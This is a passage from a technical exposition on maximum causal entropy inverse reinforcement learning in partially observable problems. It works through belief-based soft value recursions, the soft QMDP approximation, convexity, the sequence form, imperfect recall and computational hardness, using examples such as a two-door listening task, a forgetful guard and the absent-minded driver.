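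With three decisions, the demonstrator still has two left after the first sound. A second sound agrees with the first with probability 0.745, which takes the belief to 0.970, and otherwise returns it to 0.5. Listening again has

Q = −0.5 + 0.745 × 1.916 + 0.255 × 0.294 ≈ 1.002,

compared with 1.1 for opening the indicated door. The model predicts that the demonstrator will open that door 52% of the time and listen again 47% of the time. The extra decision also raises the probability of listening at the start to 83%.

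### What a sound is worth

The recursion contains no separate reward for information, so a sound has value only because it changes the belief and therefore the soft value of the next decision.

To isolate this effect, suppose the demonstrator can also wait at the first of the two decisions. Waiting has the same reward as listening, −0.5, but produces no sound. The belief stays at 0.5, so the next soft value is 0.294, compared with 1.296 after listening. Hearing the sound thus raises the next soft value by 1.002. The model now predicts that the demonstrator listens 59% of the time, waits 22% of the time and opens each door about 10% of the time.

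The soft value is the sum of expected reward and entropy, and information affects both. Before the last decision, a sound raises the expected reward from −0.77 to 0.78. It also makes the choice more predictable, which lowers the entropy from 1.07 to 0.51 nats, so the net gain is about 1.00. An agent that always took the best action would value the sound at 1.6, because the sound would raise its expected reward from −0.5 to 1.1.

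A second sound is worth much less. It raises the expected soft value of the last decision from 1.296 to 1.502, and this gain of about 0.21 is smaller than the 0.5 penalty for listening. The model still predicts a second listen almost half the time, largely because listening leaves another decision to make, whose entropy adds to the value of listening. A learner should therefore be cautious about inferring that people enjoy listening when they do it for longer than the information justifies.

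Other models reward uncertain outcomes directly. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) has almost the same recursion over beliefs, with a log-sum-exp over actions, but replaces the external reward with a term for the entropy of the next observable state and belief. Under that model, an action whose effect on the belief is hard to predict has value even if the agent never uses the information. In the maximum causal entropy model, an observation, such as a sound, that came after the last decision would have no value.

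### A shortcut that reveals the state too soon

A cheaper method solves the problem as though the state were visible, and then averages the resulting soft Q values over the belief:

Q̄_t(b,a) = Σ_s b(s) Q_t(s,a).

The policy is proportional to exp Q̄. *Anderson Acceleration for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Park, Shin and Yang, 2022) calls this shortcut soft QMDP, after the ordinary version, QMDP. The method needs only one value for each state and action, so the learner never has to solve a problem over a continuum of beliefs.

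In the two-door problem, an agent that knew where the prize was would have a soft value at the last decision of

log(e^2 + e^−4 + e^−0.5) ≈ 2.081.

This value is the same wherever the prize is, so averaging it over the belief leaves it unchanged. The shortcut gives listening a Q value of −0.5 + 2.081 = 1.581. Opening a door ends the episode, so its Q value is still −1. The resulting probability of listening is 0.869, compared with the correct 0.751.

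The shortcut overvalues listening because it assumes that the demonstrator will know the state after one step. It accounts for uncertainty about the current state but not about the next one. Waiting in silence would therefore have the same Q value as listening, 1.581. If both actions were available, the shortcut would predict each 46% of the time.

This would also distort the inferred reward. Suppose the learner knows the weights for the two doors and chooses the listening weight to match the 75% of demonstrators who listen first. With the shortcut, it would infer a weight of −1.24 instead of the true −0.5, making listening seem more than twice as unpleasant as it is. If the learner instead assumed that the demonstrator could already see the prize, it would underestimate how unpleasant listening is.

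Delecki, Wray and colleagues (2024) warn in *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* that the approximation may perform poorly when a problem involves actions that gather information. These are often the most important actions for a learner to explain under partial observability.

Park and colleagues do prove an error bound. The soft and ordinary versions of QMDP differ by at most

γτ log|A| / (1 − γ),

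where γ is the discount factor on future rewards, τ is a temperature that controls the randomness, and |A| is the number of actions. However, this compares two versions of the same shortcut. It doesn't limit how far either is from the correct value over beliefs. Their experiments also use ordinary QMDP as the standard. They report up to 93% fewer iterations without a worse policy, which is useful for planning but does not show that the method would infer the right reward.

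One repair is to use the belief recursion for the first few steps and the shortcut after that. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) proves that, for ordinary planning with a discount factor, the error from the shortcut then shrinks geometrically with the number of belief steps. The argument should carry over to soft values, since Chang and colleagues prove that each backward step of the discounted soft recursion also shrinks errors by the discount factor.

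In the two-door problem, the shortcut gives the correct soft values at the last decision, 1.296 and 0.294, because there is no next state to reveal. A single step of the belief recursion from those values is then enough to give listening its correct value of 0.796.

### A curve instead of straight pieces

Tan and Xu also show that the shortcut is exact for any part of the value that is linear in the belief, so its error comes from the nonlinear part. The shape of the value function also determines which algorithms can compute it exactly.

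The soft value is convex in the belief, which means its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. At the last decision, each Q value is linear in the belief, and the log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex.

For earlier decisions, the proof again works backwards. The future part of Q is a sum of terms P(o|b,a) V_(t+1)(b_(a,o)). Each term has the form c·V(x/c), where x is the numerator of Bayes' rule and c is its denominator, P(o|b,a). Both are linear in b, so each term is convex whenever V is. Adding the terms and the expected reward keeps Q convex. Log-sum-exp preserves this convexity because it is convex and increases with each Q value. Ordinary POMDP values are also convex, and *Convex Is Back* (2025) uses this property to train neural networks to solve POMDPs.

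Because the soft value is convex in the belief, information never lowers it on average, even though information can reduce entropy. The possible beliefs after an observation average to the belief that the demonstrator would have without it, so the average soft value over those beliefs is at least the soft value at their average. In the two-door problem, the soft value averages 1.296 with the observation and is 0.294 without it.

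Convexity also explains why the averaged shortcut never undervalues an action. Averaging the values of the known states gives a straight line between the two ends of the curve, and a convex curve never rises above that line. In the two-door problem, the line is flat at 2.081, well above the middle of the curve.

Ordinary finite-horizon POMDP values are also piecewise linear in the belief, which makes exact solutions possible. At the last decision of the two-door problem, the ordinary value is the largest of 6p − 4, 2 − 6p and −0.5, so its graph has three straight pieces that meet at beliefs of about 0.417 and 0.583. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) recounts Sondik's theorem that every backward step preserves this form. An exact solver can therefore store the value function as a finite set of linear functions, known as alpha vectors,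 even though there are infinitely many beliefs.

The soft value at the same decision is

V(p) = log( e^(6p−4) + e^(2−6p) + e^(−0.5) ).

The second derivative of the soft value with respect to the belief is the variance of the slopes 6, −6 and 0, weighted by the action probabilities. It is 19.7 at a belief of 0.5 and 6.4 at 0.85. The variance is always positive because the slopes differ and the soft policy gives every action some probability. The graph therefore has no straight segments, and no finite set of alpha vectors can reproduce it exactly.

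The curve can still be close to the straight pieces. With three actions, log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most log 3, or about 1.10. At the last decision, the gap is 0.79 at a belief of 0.5, where the actions have similar values, and only 0.08 when the demonstrator knows where the prize is. In a short problem with a known starting belief, the learner doesn't need the whole curve. It can run the recursion on only the beliefs the demonstrator could reach, which is why the table above was enough to solve the two-door problem.

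Delecki and colleagues start from the same objective, expected reward plus policy entropy, and derive the same log-sum-exp over beliefs. They then approximate the curve from below with alpha vectors. Their published update includes the expected reward of the next decision but omits that decision's entropy. In the two-door problem, with no discounting and a temperature of 1, it would give listening a value of no more than 0.6, the ordinary planner's value, instead of 0.796. Their solver therefore approximates a somewhat different quantity from the soft value they derive.

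The name "entropy-regularised POMDP" can also refer to a different problem. In *Entropy-Regularized Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the entropy terms are part of the cost and do not measure randomness in the policy. The agent still chooses the best action. The paper approximates the curved cost with linear pieces, so standard POMDP solvers can compute the value with a bounded error. Approximating the cost this way wouldn't be enough for the maximum causal entropy model, because log-sum-exp introduces new curvature at every decision.

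### When everything is linear and Gaussian

The recursion has an exact solution in one class of problems with continuous states and actions. In these problems, the next state and the observation are linear functions with added Gaussian noise, the reward is quadratic, and the starting belief is Gaussian. The belief then stays Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance describe it completely. Chen and Ziebart (2015) studied this class in *Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems* because the difficulty of inference had limited the method's use in general POMDPs.

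Suppose a demonstrator steers a boat through fog towards a buoy at position 0. The boat is at x, the demonstrator moves it by u, and a current adds a random displacement with variance 1. The reward is −u² − (x + u)², which penalises effort and distance from the buoy. After each move, the demonstrator gets a position reading whose error has variance 2.

The Kalman filter, which is Bayes' rule for linear-Gaussian problems, tracks the estimated position μ and its variance. If the variance is 1 before a move, the current raises it to 2. The new reading also has variance 2, so the filter moves the estimate halfway from the prediction to the reading, and the variance falls back to 1. The size of the move u affects the predicted position but not the variance.

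At the last decision, averaging the reward over the belief gives

Q(b,u) = −u² − (μ + u)² − 1 = −2(u + μ/2)² − μ²/2 − 1.

Actions are continuous here, so an integral replaces the sum in log-sum-exp. The action density is proportional to exp Q, so the action is normally distributed with mean −μ/2 and variance 1/4. If the demonstrator estimates that the boat is 4 metres to the right of the buoy, it moves the boat 2 metres to the left on average, with a standard deviation of half a metre.

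The soft value is again quadratic in μ, so the same calculation can continue backwards. One decision earlier, the average move is −0.6μ with a variance of 0.2. The demonstrator corrects a little more strongly because an error at this step also affects the next decision.

The average move is the one an ordinary optimal controller would make if μ were the true position. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) proves the result for visible states, where the maximum entropy policy is the usual linear control plus independent Gaussian noise. *I See What You See* (Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues, 2017) derives it for hidden states, with the Kalman filter's estimate in place of the state.

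Doubling both penalties would leave the average move at −μ/2 but halve the variance to 1/8. The learner can therefore infer the ratio between the two penalties from the average move and their overall size from the variance.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the visible-state version in a helicopter simulator. They generated five 100-step demonstrations by adding noise to a hover controller, then tried to recover the cost function. Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, produced poor controllers because no optimal trajectory could match the noisy demonstrations. The optimal controller for the cost inferred by maximum causal entropy performed better than the demonstrations under the true cost. With quadratic costs, this controller is guaranteed to do at least as well as the demonstrations.

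### Why the boat's pilot never looks for information

The demonstrator in the boat has no reason to seek information, because no move can get it a more accurate reading, although one would raise its soft value. The variance of its estimate reduces Q by the same amount for every move, so this reduction cancels when the model computes the action probabilities. The demonstrator therefore steers the same way in thick and thin fog if its estimate is the same.

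Control theorists call the ordinary form of this result the separation principle, because the designer can build the filter and the controller separately and then combine them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) bases its proof on the same fact, that the error covariance does not depend on the control. The averaged shortcut also gives the correct policy here, because its false assumption that the position will soon be revealed changes the value of every move by the same amount.

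The solution is therefore convenient, but it leaves out the behaviour that makes the two-door problem interesting, which is giving up reward to gain information. A learner could fit the boat's steering perfectly without explaining why someone would do this.

The separation principle fails when actions affect what the agent observes. The controller must then weigh the immediate cost of an action against the information it brings, as *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) explains. Even a modest change can make the usual controller with a Kalman filter suboptimal. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) shows this for observations that depend on the product of the state and the control.

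Schmitt and colleagues keep most of the closed form while letting the demonstrator choose between sensors. They modelled 17 drivers who had to stay in their lane on a public motorway while typing digits shown on a screen. At each moment the driver chooses how to steer and where to look. Looking at the road gives more accurate information about the car's position, while looking at a display helps with the typing.

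In their solution, the steering is still Gaussian around a linear function of the estimated position. Where the driver looks depends on the sequence of earlier glances but not on the estimate, because the variance depends on which sensors the driver has used and not on their readings. Under this model, if two drivers have made the same earlier glances, one who believes the car has drifted towards the edge of the lane is no more likely to look up than one who believes it is centred, though real drivers may well behave differently.

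The number of possible glance sequences also grows exponentially with time. To keep the calculation exact, Schmitt and colleagues assumed that as soon as drivers look back at the road, their belief becomes what it would have been if they had never looked away. They also limited the sequences to 7.5 seconds.

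## Why the model requires perfect recall

The calculations over histories and beliefs both assume that the demonstrator remembers what it has learned, so when it opens a door, it still knows which sound it heard. Ziebart and colleagues require this in a footnote to their 2010 paper. At each decision, the demonstrator must still observe everything it observed at earlier decisions, except observations that provide no more information about future rewards given everything it observes now.

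A demonstrator with perfect recall in this sense can still forget a lot. If it sees the full state, it can forget how it got there. In the two-door problem, it can forget the order of the sounds, as long as it remembers how many came from each side.

Game theorists use a stricter definition. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) requires a decision maker to remember every action it has taken and everything it knew at each decision, relevant or not. The learner can assume this complete memory and get the same answer, because the best policy over full histories ignores whatever is irrelevant.

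### Choosing variables that make the problem convex

A maximisation problem is convex if its objective is concave and the set of allowed solutions contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. Every local maximum is then a global maximum, so an algorithm that keeps improving its solution cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

The problem is not convex in the action probabilities P(a_t|h_t), which are the obvious choice of variables. The probability of an episode multiplies them together, so the feature expectations contain products of unknowns. Gleave and Toyer note that the problem is generally not convex in these probabilities even when the state is visible.

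The solution is to treat the products themselves as the variables. Define

x(h_t,a_t) = P(a_1|h_1) × P(a_2|h_2) × ... × P(a_t|h_t).

Here x is the demonstrator's contribution to the probability of reaching h_t and then taking action a_t. The observation probabilities are a separate factor. At the end of an episode, x is the causally conditioned probability P(A||O). Game theorists call this representation the sequence form. Von Stengel explains it in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* as a change of variables that makes a player's expected payoff linear.

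The x values must be non-negative and satisfy two sets of equations:

Σ_a x(h_1,a) = 1 for every first history h_1

Σ_a x(h_t,a) = x(h_(t-1),a_(t-1)) for every later history h_t.

In the two-decision version of the two-door problem, the model listens first with probability 0.751, so x is 0.751 for that action. After a sound from the left, the x values for opening the left door, opening the right door and listening again are 0.617, 0.009 and 0.125, which add up to 0.751. The values after a sound from the right have the same total. The equations enforce causal conditioning through these equal totals, so the probability of listening first cannot depend on the sound that follows.

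All these equations are linear in x, and so are the feature expectations:

E[ Σ_t f(h_t,a_t) ] = Σ P(o_1,...,o_t||a_1,...,a_(t-1)) x(h_t,a_t) f(h_t,a_t),

where the sum on the right runs over all histories and actions. The learner already knows everything in it except x. For example, opening the left door after a sound from the left adds 0.425 times its x value to the expected number of correct doors, because that sound occurs half the time and is correct 85% of the time.

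The causal entropy is a sum over complete episodes,

H(A||O) = Σ P(O||A) × ( −x log x ), with x = P(A||O).

The function −x log x is strictly concave, and the weights P(O||A) are fixed and non-negative, so the entropy is concave. The problem is therefore convex, and its solution is unique except for the policy's choices at histories that never occur.

To get the action probabilities back, the learner divides each x by the one before it:

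P(a_t|h_t) = x(h_t,a_t) / x(h_(t-1),a_(t-1)).

Von Stengel points out that this step requires perfect recall. If the demonstrator has forgotten its last action, several denominators are possible, and they may give different results.

The hidden prize affects only the fixed coefficients, so it does not stop the problem from being convex. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) use a similar change of variables for mean-field games, which model very large populations of interacting agents. Their problem is not convex in the policy, but it is convex in how often each state and action occur together.

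### Kuhn's theorem

A player can randomise over a sequence of decisions in two ways. In a behavioural strategy, the player randomises separately at each decision, as in the maximum causal entropy policy. In a mixed strategy, the player picks a complete plan at random before the start and then follows it. Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, then for every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that gives each outcome the same probability as the mixed strategy does.

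This matters when a learner combines records from different people. Suppose half the demonstrators open the left door at once, and would also open it if they had heard a sound. The other half always listen and then open the indicated door. Averaging the x values of the two plans gives 0.5 for opening the left door at once, 0.5 for listening, and 0.5 for listening and then following the sound. Dividing the third value by the second gives a probability of 1 for following the sound after listening. This single behavioural strategy finds the prize 67.5% of the time, the same rate as the whole group.

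Averaging the action probabilities would give a different result. After a sound from the right, the averaged policy would choose the left door half the time, because the first group would choose that door there, even though it never reaches that situation. The averaged policy would find the prize only 59% of the time.

A learner could also make the problem linear by giving every complete plan its own probability, but there are usually far too many plans. The two-decision problem has 27 plans but only nine x values. Von Stengel mentions a simplified poker game where a player has 13 decision points and 8,192 plans.

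### A guard who forgets

The simplest failure involves two actions and no observations. A guard makes two rounds each night and chooses to walk each one clockwise or anticlockwise. The only feature is whether the two directions differ, which they do on 90% of nights.

If the guard remembers the first round, the maximum entropy policy is to choose a direction at random and then reverse it with probability 0.9. The first choice has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the second 0.325, for a total of 1.018.

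Now suppose the guard knows which round it is but has forgotten the direction of the first. Let p and q be the probabilities of going clockwise on the first and second rounds. The two choices are independent, so the constraint is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.9.

The maximum entropy is now only 0.413 nats. It is reached at two solutions, p = 0.947 with q = 0.053 and p = 0.053 with q = 0.947. A guard who cannot remember the first direction has to rely on a habit, such as starting clockwise and finishing anticlockwise.

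| First and second rounds | With recall | Forgetful, usually clockwise first | Forgetful, usually anticlockwise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise, anticlockwise | 0.450 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| Anticlockwise, clockwise | 0.450 | 0.003 | 0.897 |
| Clockwise both times | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Anticlockwise both times | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Entropy in nats | 1.018 | 0.413 | 0.413 |

Averaging the two forgetful policies gives p = q = 0.5, which makes the directions differ only half the time. The average of two allowed policies is therefore not allowed, and the problem is not convex.

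Changing to the x variables doesn't help. In the table, the column with recall is exactly the average of the two forgetful columns, so it satisfies every linear constraint. The forgetful guard cannot produce these probabilities, because independence adds a quadratic constraint that the product of the first two probabilities must equal the product of the other two. Both products are 0.0025 in the forgetful columns, but with recall they are 0.2025 and 0.0025.

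Under partial observability, the nonconvexity comes from limiting the demonstrator's memory rather than from hidden states themselves. The guard's problem is nonconvex even though the guard observes the full state, and the two-door problem is convex even though it has a hidden state.

The guard could get around the problem by tossing a coin at the start of the night to choose between the two habits, but would then have to remember the result. This is a mixed strategy, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) excludes mixed strategies because they imply a form of memory. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows that mixed strategies can make up for all the missing recall under a condition called A-loss, which roughly means that a player has forgotten only things that follow from its own actions. A coin could not replace a forgotten sound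 in the two-door problem, because nobody can plan in advance which sound they will hear.

The same mathematics describes two guards who share a goal but cannot communicate. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with this interpretation, which treats a forgetful decision maker as an organisation whose members act at different times. Ziebart and colleagues encounter similar products of policies in their pursuit game when they consider maximising the entropy of all agents together. They instead update one agent at a time and accept that the result may not be optimal.

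### What else stops working

The backward recursion relies on being able to solve the last decision first. Let θ be the reward for going in different directions. The forgetful guard's second choice satisfies

log( q / (1 − q) ) = θ(1 − 2p),

so it depends on p, which a backward calculation has not reached yet. The first choice depends on q in the same way, so the learner has to solve both equations together.

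With θ = 3.23, both habits in the table satisfy these equations, and so does p = q = 0.5. This third solution has a lower sum of expected reward and entropy, 3.00 compared with 3.32 for the other two. But an algorithm that started there and updated one round at a time would stay there, because p and q are already best responses to each other.

The weight also becomes harder to identify. For any θ between −2 and 2, the forgetful guard's best policy is to choose both directions at random. A guard with a weight of 1.5 would like to alternate but gains too little from a fixed habit to give up the entropy, so his records look the same as those of a guard who doesn't care about alternating.

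The duality argument, which turns the constrained problem into a search over weights, can also fail without perfect recall. It holds in the example with two directions, but suppose the guard has three routes and the feature is taking the same one twice. The best forgetful policy repeats a route a third of the time until the weight reaches about 2.77, then jumps to half the time. No weight gives a rate in between. If the recorded rate is 40%, gradient steps will move the weight back and forth across 2.77 without ever matching that rate. With recall, a weight of 0.29 gives 40%.

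Finally, the guarantee about log-loss no longer holds for the fitted policy. If the learner fits the clockwise-first habit and the guard has the opposite one, the expected log-loss is 5.58 nats per night, compared with 1.39 for predicting both directions at random. The model with recall has a loss of 1.018 against either habit. The learner can remember the first round when predicting the second, even if the guard cannot.

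### Assuming recall anyway

Real people forget, but a learner could assume that they don't. As the guard example shows, its predictions would keep their worst-case guarantee. The inferred weights are a bigger concern, because the learner attributes the effects of forgetting to a lower weight. If a forgetful guard with a weight of 3.23 alternates on 90% of nights, a learner that assumes recall will infer a weight of 2.20. For the guard with a weight of 1.5, it will infer zero.

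Forgetting can also lead to actions that would make no sense if the person remembered. For example, a mechanic who forgets a test result may run the test again. A learner that assumes perfect recall treats the mechanic as still knowing the result, so it may infer that they repeated the test for the fee.

In some cases the inferred weight even has the wrong sign. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an absent-minded driver on a motorway with two exits. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving on past both pays 1. The driver cannot tell the exits apart or remember passing one. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is

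4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when the probability of continuing is p = 2/3. Always continuing yields only 1 and always leaving yields 0, so the driver does better by randomising. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld et al., 2023) contrasts this with a POMDP, where an agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise to maximise its expected reward.

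Suppose a learner records many such trips, assumes that the driver knows which exit is which, and uses the payoff as the only feature. The driver leaves at the second exit only a third of the time, which is less often than someone choosing at random would. Fitting the maximum causal entropy model therefore gives the payoff a weight of about −0.12, as though the driver slightly preferred lower payoffs.

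Even a learner that models the driver as absent-minded needs an assumption about how such a driver reasons. A driver who follows the best plan and reaches an exit should assign probability 0.6 to it being the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that if the driver then chose p afresh for the rest of the trip, he would pick 1/3 instead of 2/3, even though the payoffs have not changed. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no inconsistency.

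The disagreement is about what the driver controls. Suppose the driver can change only the current choice and will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Continuing then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving has 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. This seems the better account of a single choice, but a learner studying real people can't assume they all reason this way. Perfect recall removes the disagreement, because a good plan then remains good at every later decision.

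### Modelling the memory

The alternative is to specify what the demonstrator remembers. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, by Lauritzen and Nilsson, does this with limited-memory influence diagrams. These are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards in which the arrows into a decision show exactly what the decision maker knows at that point.

One example is a pig breeder who decides whether to pay for an injection after a vet's monthly test of each pig for a disease. This is an ordinary POMDP if the breeder keeps records, but without them the breeder knows only the current test result and the pig's age.

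Suppose two pigs test positive in the second month, and neither had an injection in the first. One also tested positive in the first month, and the other tested negative. The breeder without records has to treat them alike, although with Lauritzen and Nilsson's probabilities the first pig has a 90% chance of being ill and the second has a 69% chance.

That breeder's belief also depends on the breeder's own policy. After a positive test in the second month, the chance of illness is 75% if the breeder never treats pigs in the first month, but 70% if the breeder treats every pig that tests positive. When the breeder remembers the full history, the action probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, so the learner can compute every belief before estimating the weights. Without the full history they do not cancel, and the learner has to estimate the beliefs and the policy together.

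Lauritzen and Nilsson improve the policy for one decision at a time until no single change helps, which guarantees only a local maximum. Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, give an exact algorithm, although the problem is hard in general. Neither method solves the maximum causal entropy problem without modification. Both methods can restrict their search to deterministic strategies because, as Piccione and Rubinstein prove, some deterministic strategy is always at least as good as any random one unless the decision maker is absent-minded, like the driver, but adding entropy to the objective makes the best strategy random.

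Another option is to make the memory part of the state. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) models the agent as a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them. It then turns the problem into finding a memoryless policy for a larger POMDP whose state includes the contents of the memory. One bit that stores the direction of the first round would give the guard perfect recall.

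The learner has to know what the demonstrator's memory stores, which is easier when the demonstrator is a machine than when it is a person. Tewolde and colleagues mention an AI driving assistant that takes over when the human driver makes a major error. The assistant is not allowed to store information about the driver, so its designers know exactly what it forgets.

With human demonstrators, the learner may have to infer both what they remember and their reward from the same records. If half the guards habitually start clockwise and the other half counterclockwise, their combined records have exactly the same distribution as those of guards with perfect recall. Separate records for each guard would reveal the difference, because a forgetful guard nearly always starts in the same direction.

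## How hard exact computation is

Computers often can't solve the maximum causal entropy problem quickly, even though perfect recall makes it convex. This is because the problem has a separate set of variables for every observation history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

### Counting the histories

Suppose there are three actions and two possible observations, and the demonstrator gets an observation before each decision. By the tenth decision it has had ten observations and taken nine actions, so the number of possible histories is

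2^10 × 3^9 = 20,155,392.

Each history has three x values, one per action, for a total of about 73 million variables over all ten decisions. Every further decision multiplies the number of histories by six, so there are over 10^15 histories at the twentieth. If the demonstrator could instead see a state with two possible values, ten decisions would need only 60 variables, one for each combination of state, action and decision. Standard algorithms for convex problems take time polynomial in the number of variables, which here grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

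The dual has only one variable per feature, but to evaluate it at a single set of weights, the learner has to run the recursion over every history.

Beliefs help when many histories lead to the same belief, as in the two-door problem. When they don't, the learner could round each belief to the nearest point on a grid, but with 20 hidden states, a grid in steps of 0.1 has about 20 million points. Exact solvers for ordinary POMDPs store alpha vectors instead. According to *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the number of vectors after i backward steps can be on the order of |A|^(|Θ|^(i−1)), where |Θ| is the number of observations. With three actions and two observations, ten steps give 3^512, which has 245 digits. Many of these vectors are usually redundant, but finding the useful ones is also intractable.

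### Results for ordinary planning

These counts only show that certain algorithms are slow. To prove limits that apply to every algorithm, complexity theorists sort problems into classes. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the length of their description. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

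Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a given POMDP has a policy whose expected total reward over T decisions is at least a target c. The same problem takes polynomial time if the state is visible, and is NP-complete if the state is hidden and there are no observations.

Planning without observations is hard because it can encode the problem of satisfying a logical formula. Suppose the formula is "(x or y) and (not x or z)". The environment secretly picks one of the two clauses at random. The agent then sets x, y and z to true or false, one per decision, and gets a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true. It can guarantee the reward only by making both clauses true, so the best expected reward is 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula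 has such an assignment is the standard NP-complete problem. Observations make planning harder still, because the agent needs a response to each one and its plan can no longer be a short list of actions.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that an agent probably can't carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited preparation. The maximum causal entropy model predicts that the demonstrator usually chooses well, but in the hardest problems a human or machine may have no practical way to do so.

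With no final decision, it is undecidable whether any policy has a value above a given threshold, which means that no algorithm answers correctly in every case, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, prove this for both discounted and undiscounted total rewards by adapting a similar result about probabilistic automata. They also extend the result to approximation, but only for undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, everything after the first 149 decisions contributes less than 0.01 to the total, so an algorithm can ignore it and still approximate the value. Enumerating the roughly 10^115 histories that remain would eventually finish.

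Restricting the demonstrator's memory doesn't make the problem easy either. A deterministic memoryless policy assigns a fixed action to each possible latest observation. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, report that deciding whether such a policy can meet a target cost is NP-complete, a result they credit to Littman's 1994 work. They prove that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a "blind" controller, which observes nothing and draws every action from the same distribution, can meet a target discounted cost. Random memoryless policies include blind controllers as a special case, so the problem is NP-hard for them too.

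The proof uses a network in which every point has three neighbours. At each step the controller chooses a point to move to, and it receives a penalty if it stays where it is or moves to a neighbour. Since it draws its moves independently, it does best by spreading them evenly over the largest group of points in which no two are neighbours. Finding the size of that group is NP-hard. The problem would be much easier if the controller could remember its last move, because it could then avoid the penalty by alternating between any two points that aren't neighbours.

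Approximate answers are also hard to compute. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) show in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that, for several kinds of POMDP, a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to guarantee a policy whose value is within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best possible. For some kinds, they prove that no such algorithm exists.

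### From ordinary values to soft values

These results are all about maximising expected reward, without entropy. Ziebart's thesis develops algorithms for efficient inference from a relaxed version of the Bellman equation. There seems to be no published theorem on the hardness of computing soft values in POMDPs, but a short argument transfers the hardness of ordinary planning to the soft problem.

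The soft value V is the largest possible sum of expected reward and entropy. Some deterministic policy earns the ordinary optimal value V* with zero entropy, so V is at least V*. No policy has more than T log|A| of entropy, so V is at most V* + T log|A|. Now multiply all the rewards by a constant κ. The optimal value becomes κV*, but the limit on the entropy stays the same. Writing V_κ for the new soft value and dividing by κ gives

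V* ≤ V_κ/κ ≤ V* + T log|A| / κ.

An algorithm for soft values can therefore compute V* to any desired accuracy if κ is large enough. In the two-decision version of the two-door problem, V* is 0.6. The soft value is 1.083 with the original rewards, while V_κ/κ is 0.658 for κ = 2 and 0.600 for κ = 5. Delecki and colleagues put a coefficient λ on the entropy, and multiplying the rewards by κ has the same effect on the policy as setting λ to 1/κ.

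The required size of κ depends on the version of the planning problem. Answering the exact question about a target c may require an exponentially large κ, because two policies can have almost equal values. This κ has only polynomially many digits, so the rescaled problem has a short description. Computing soft values is therefore PSPACE-hard if the weights can be this large.

Much smaller weights are enough for approximate planning. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites earlier proofs that approximating V* to within a constant ε is PSPACE-hard even when every reward is between 0 and 1. If κ = 2T log|A|/ε, the entropy contributes at most ε/2 to V_κ/κ, so an algorithm could miscalculate V_κ by as much as T log|A| and still give V* to within ε. With ten decisions, three actions and ε = 0.1, κ would be about 220 and the permitted error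 about 11. Approximating the soft value to within T log|A| is therefore PSPACE-hard in general, even with weights that grow only polynomially.

The same argument works for blind controllers. In a network of n points, groups of j and j − 1 points give costs that differ by 1/(j(j − 1)), and the entropy is at most log n per decision. A κ of about n² log n is therefore enough to distinguish the two costs, so the blind problem remains NP-hard when entropy is added.

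In some problems the soft value is even more informative than V*. Return to the formula with two clauses. Four of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses and four satisfy one. With no observations, the soft value is a log-sum-exp over complete plans,

V_κ = log( 4e^κ + 4e^(κ/2) ).

For κ = 20 this is about 20 + 1.386, and e^1.386 is about 4, the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. An exact soft value therefore gives the number of satisfying assignments, which computer scientists believe is harder to compute than whether one exists. Ordinary planning determines only whether one exists.

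The scaling argument doesn't carry over undecidability results. When a policy's value can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, no finite scaling factor κ is guaranteed to separate the value from the threshold. Without discounting, the total entropy may also be infinite.

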